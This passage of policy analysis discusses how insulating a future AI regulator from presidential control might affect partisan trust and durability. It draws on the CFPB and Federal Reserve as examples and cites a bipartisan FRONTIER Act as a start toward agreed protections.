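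The CFPB gives the objection some support. Only three Republicans in each house voted for the law that created the bureau. Republicans spent the next decade attacking its rules and its independence, which became one of the reasons to dismantle it. However, lenders who disliked the bureau's rules would have fought it under any structure, and an agency with less protection might not have survived 2017.

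Insulation also affects voters differently depending on whether their party holds the presidency. Suppose Democrats passed a well-insulated AI law in 2029 and Republicans won the presidency in 2032. The insulation would frustrate Republicans, but Democrats might trust the regulator more than they otherwise would because the new president couldn't easily control it. Trust falls furthest among voters whose party loses the presidency, so insulation could in principle narrow the usual swing. Any such effect is probably limited, since people have tended to trust the Federal Reserve more when their own party held the presidency, despite the Fed's independence.

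How the insulation is adopted probably matters more than how strong it is. A party that uses a brief majority to lock in its own policy gives its opponents a grievance. If both parties agree on the protections before either knows who will hold power next, neither can easily call them a trick. The FRONTIER Act is a small start toward such an agreement. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it while politicians in both parties were still undecided about AI.
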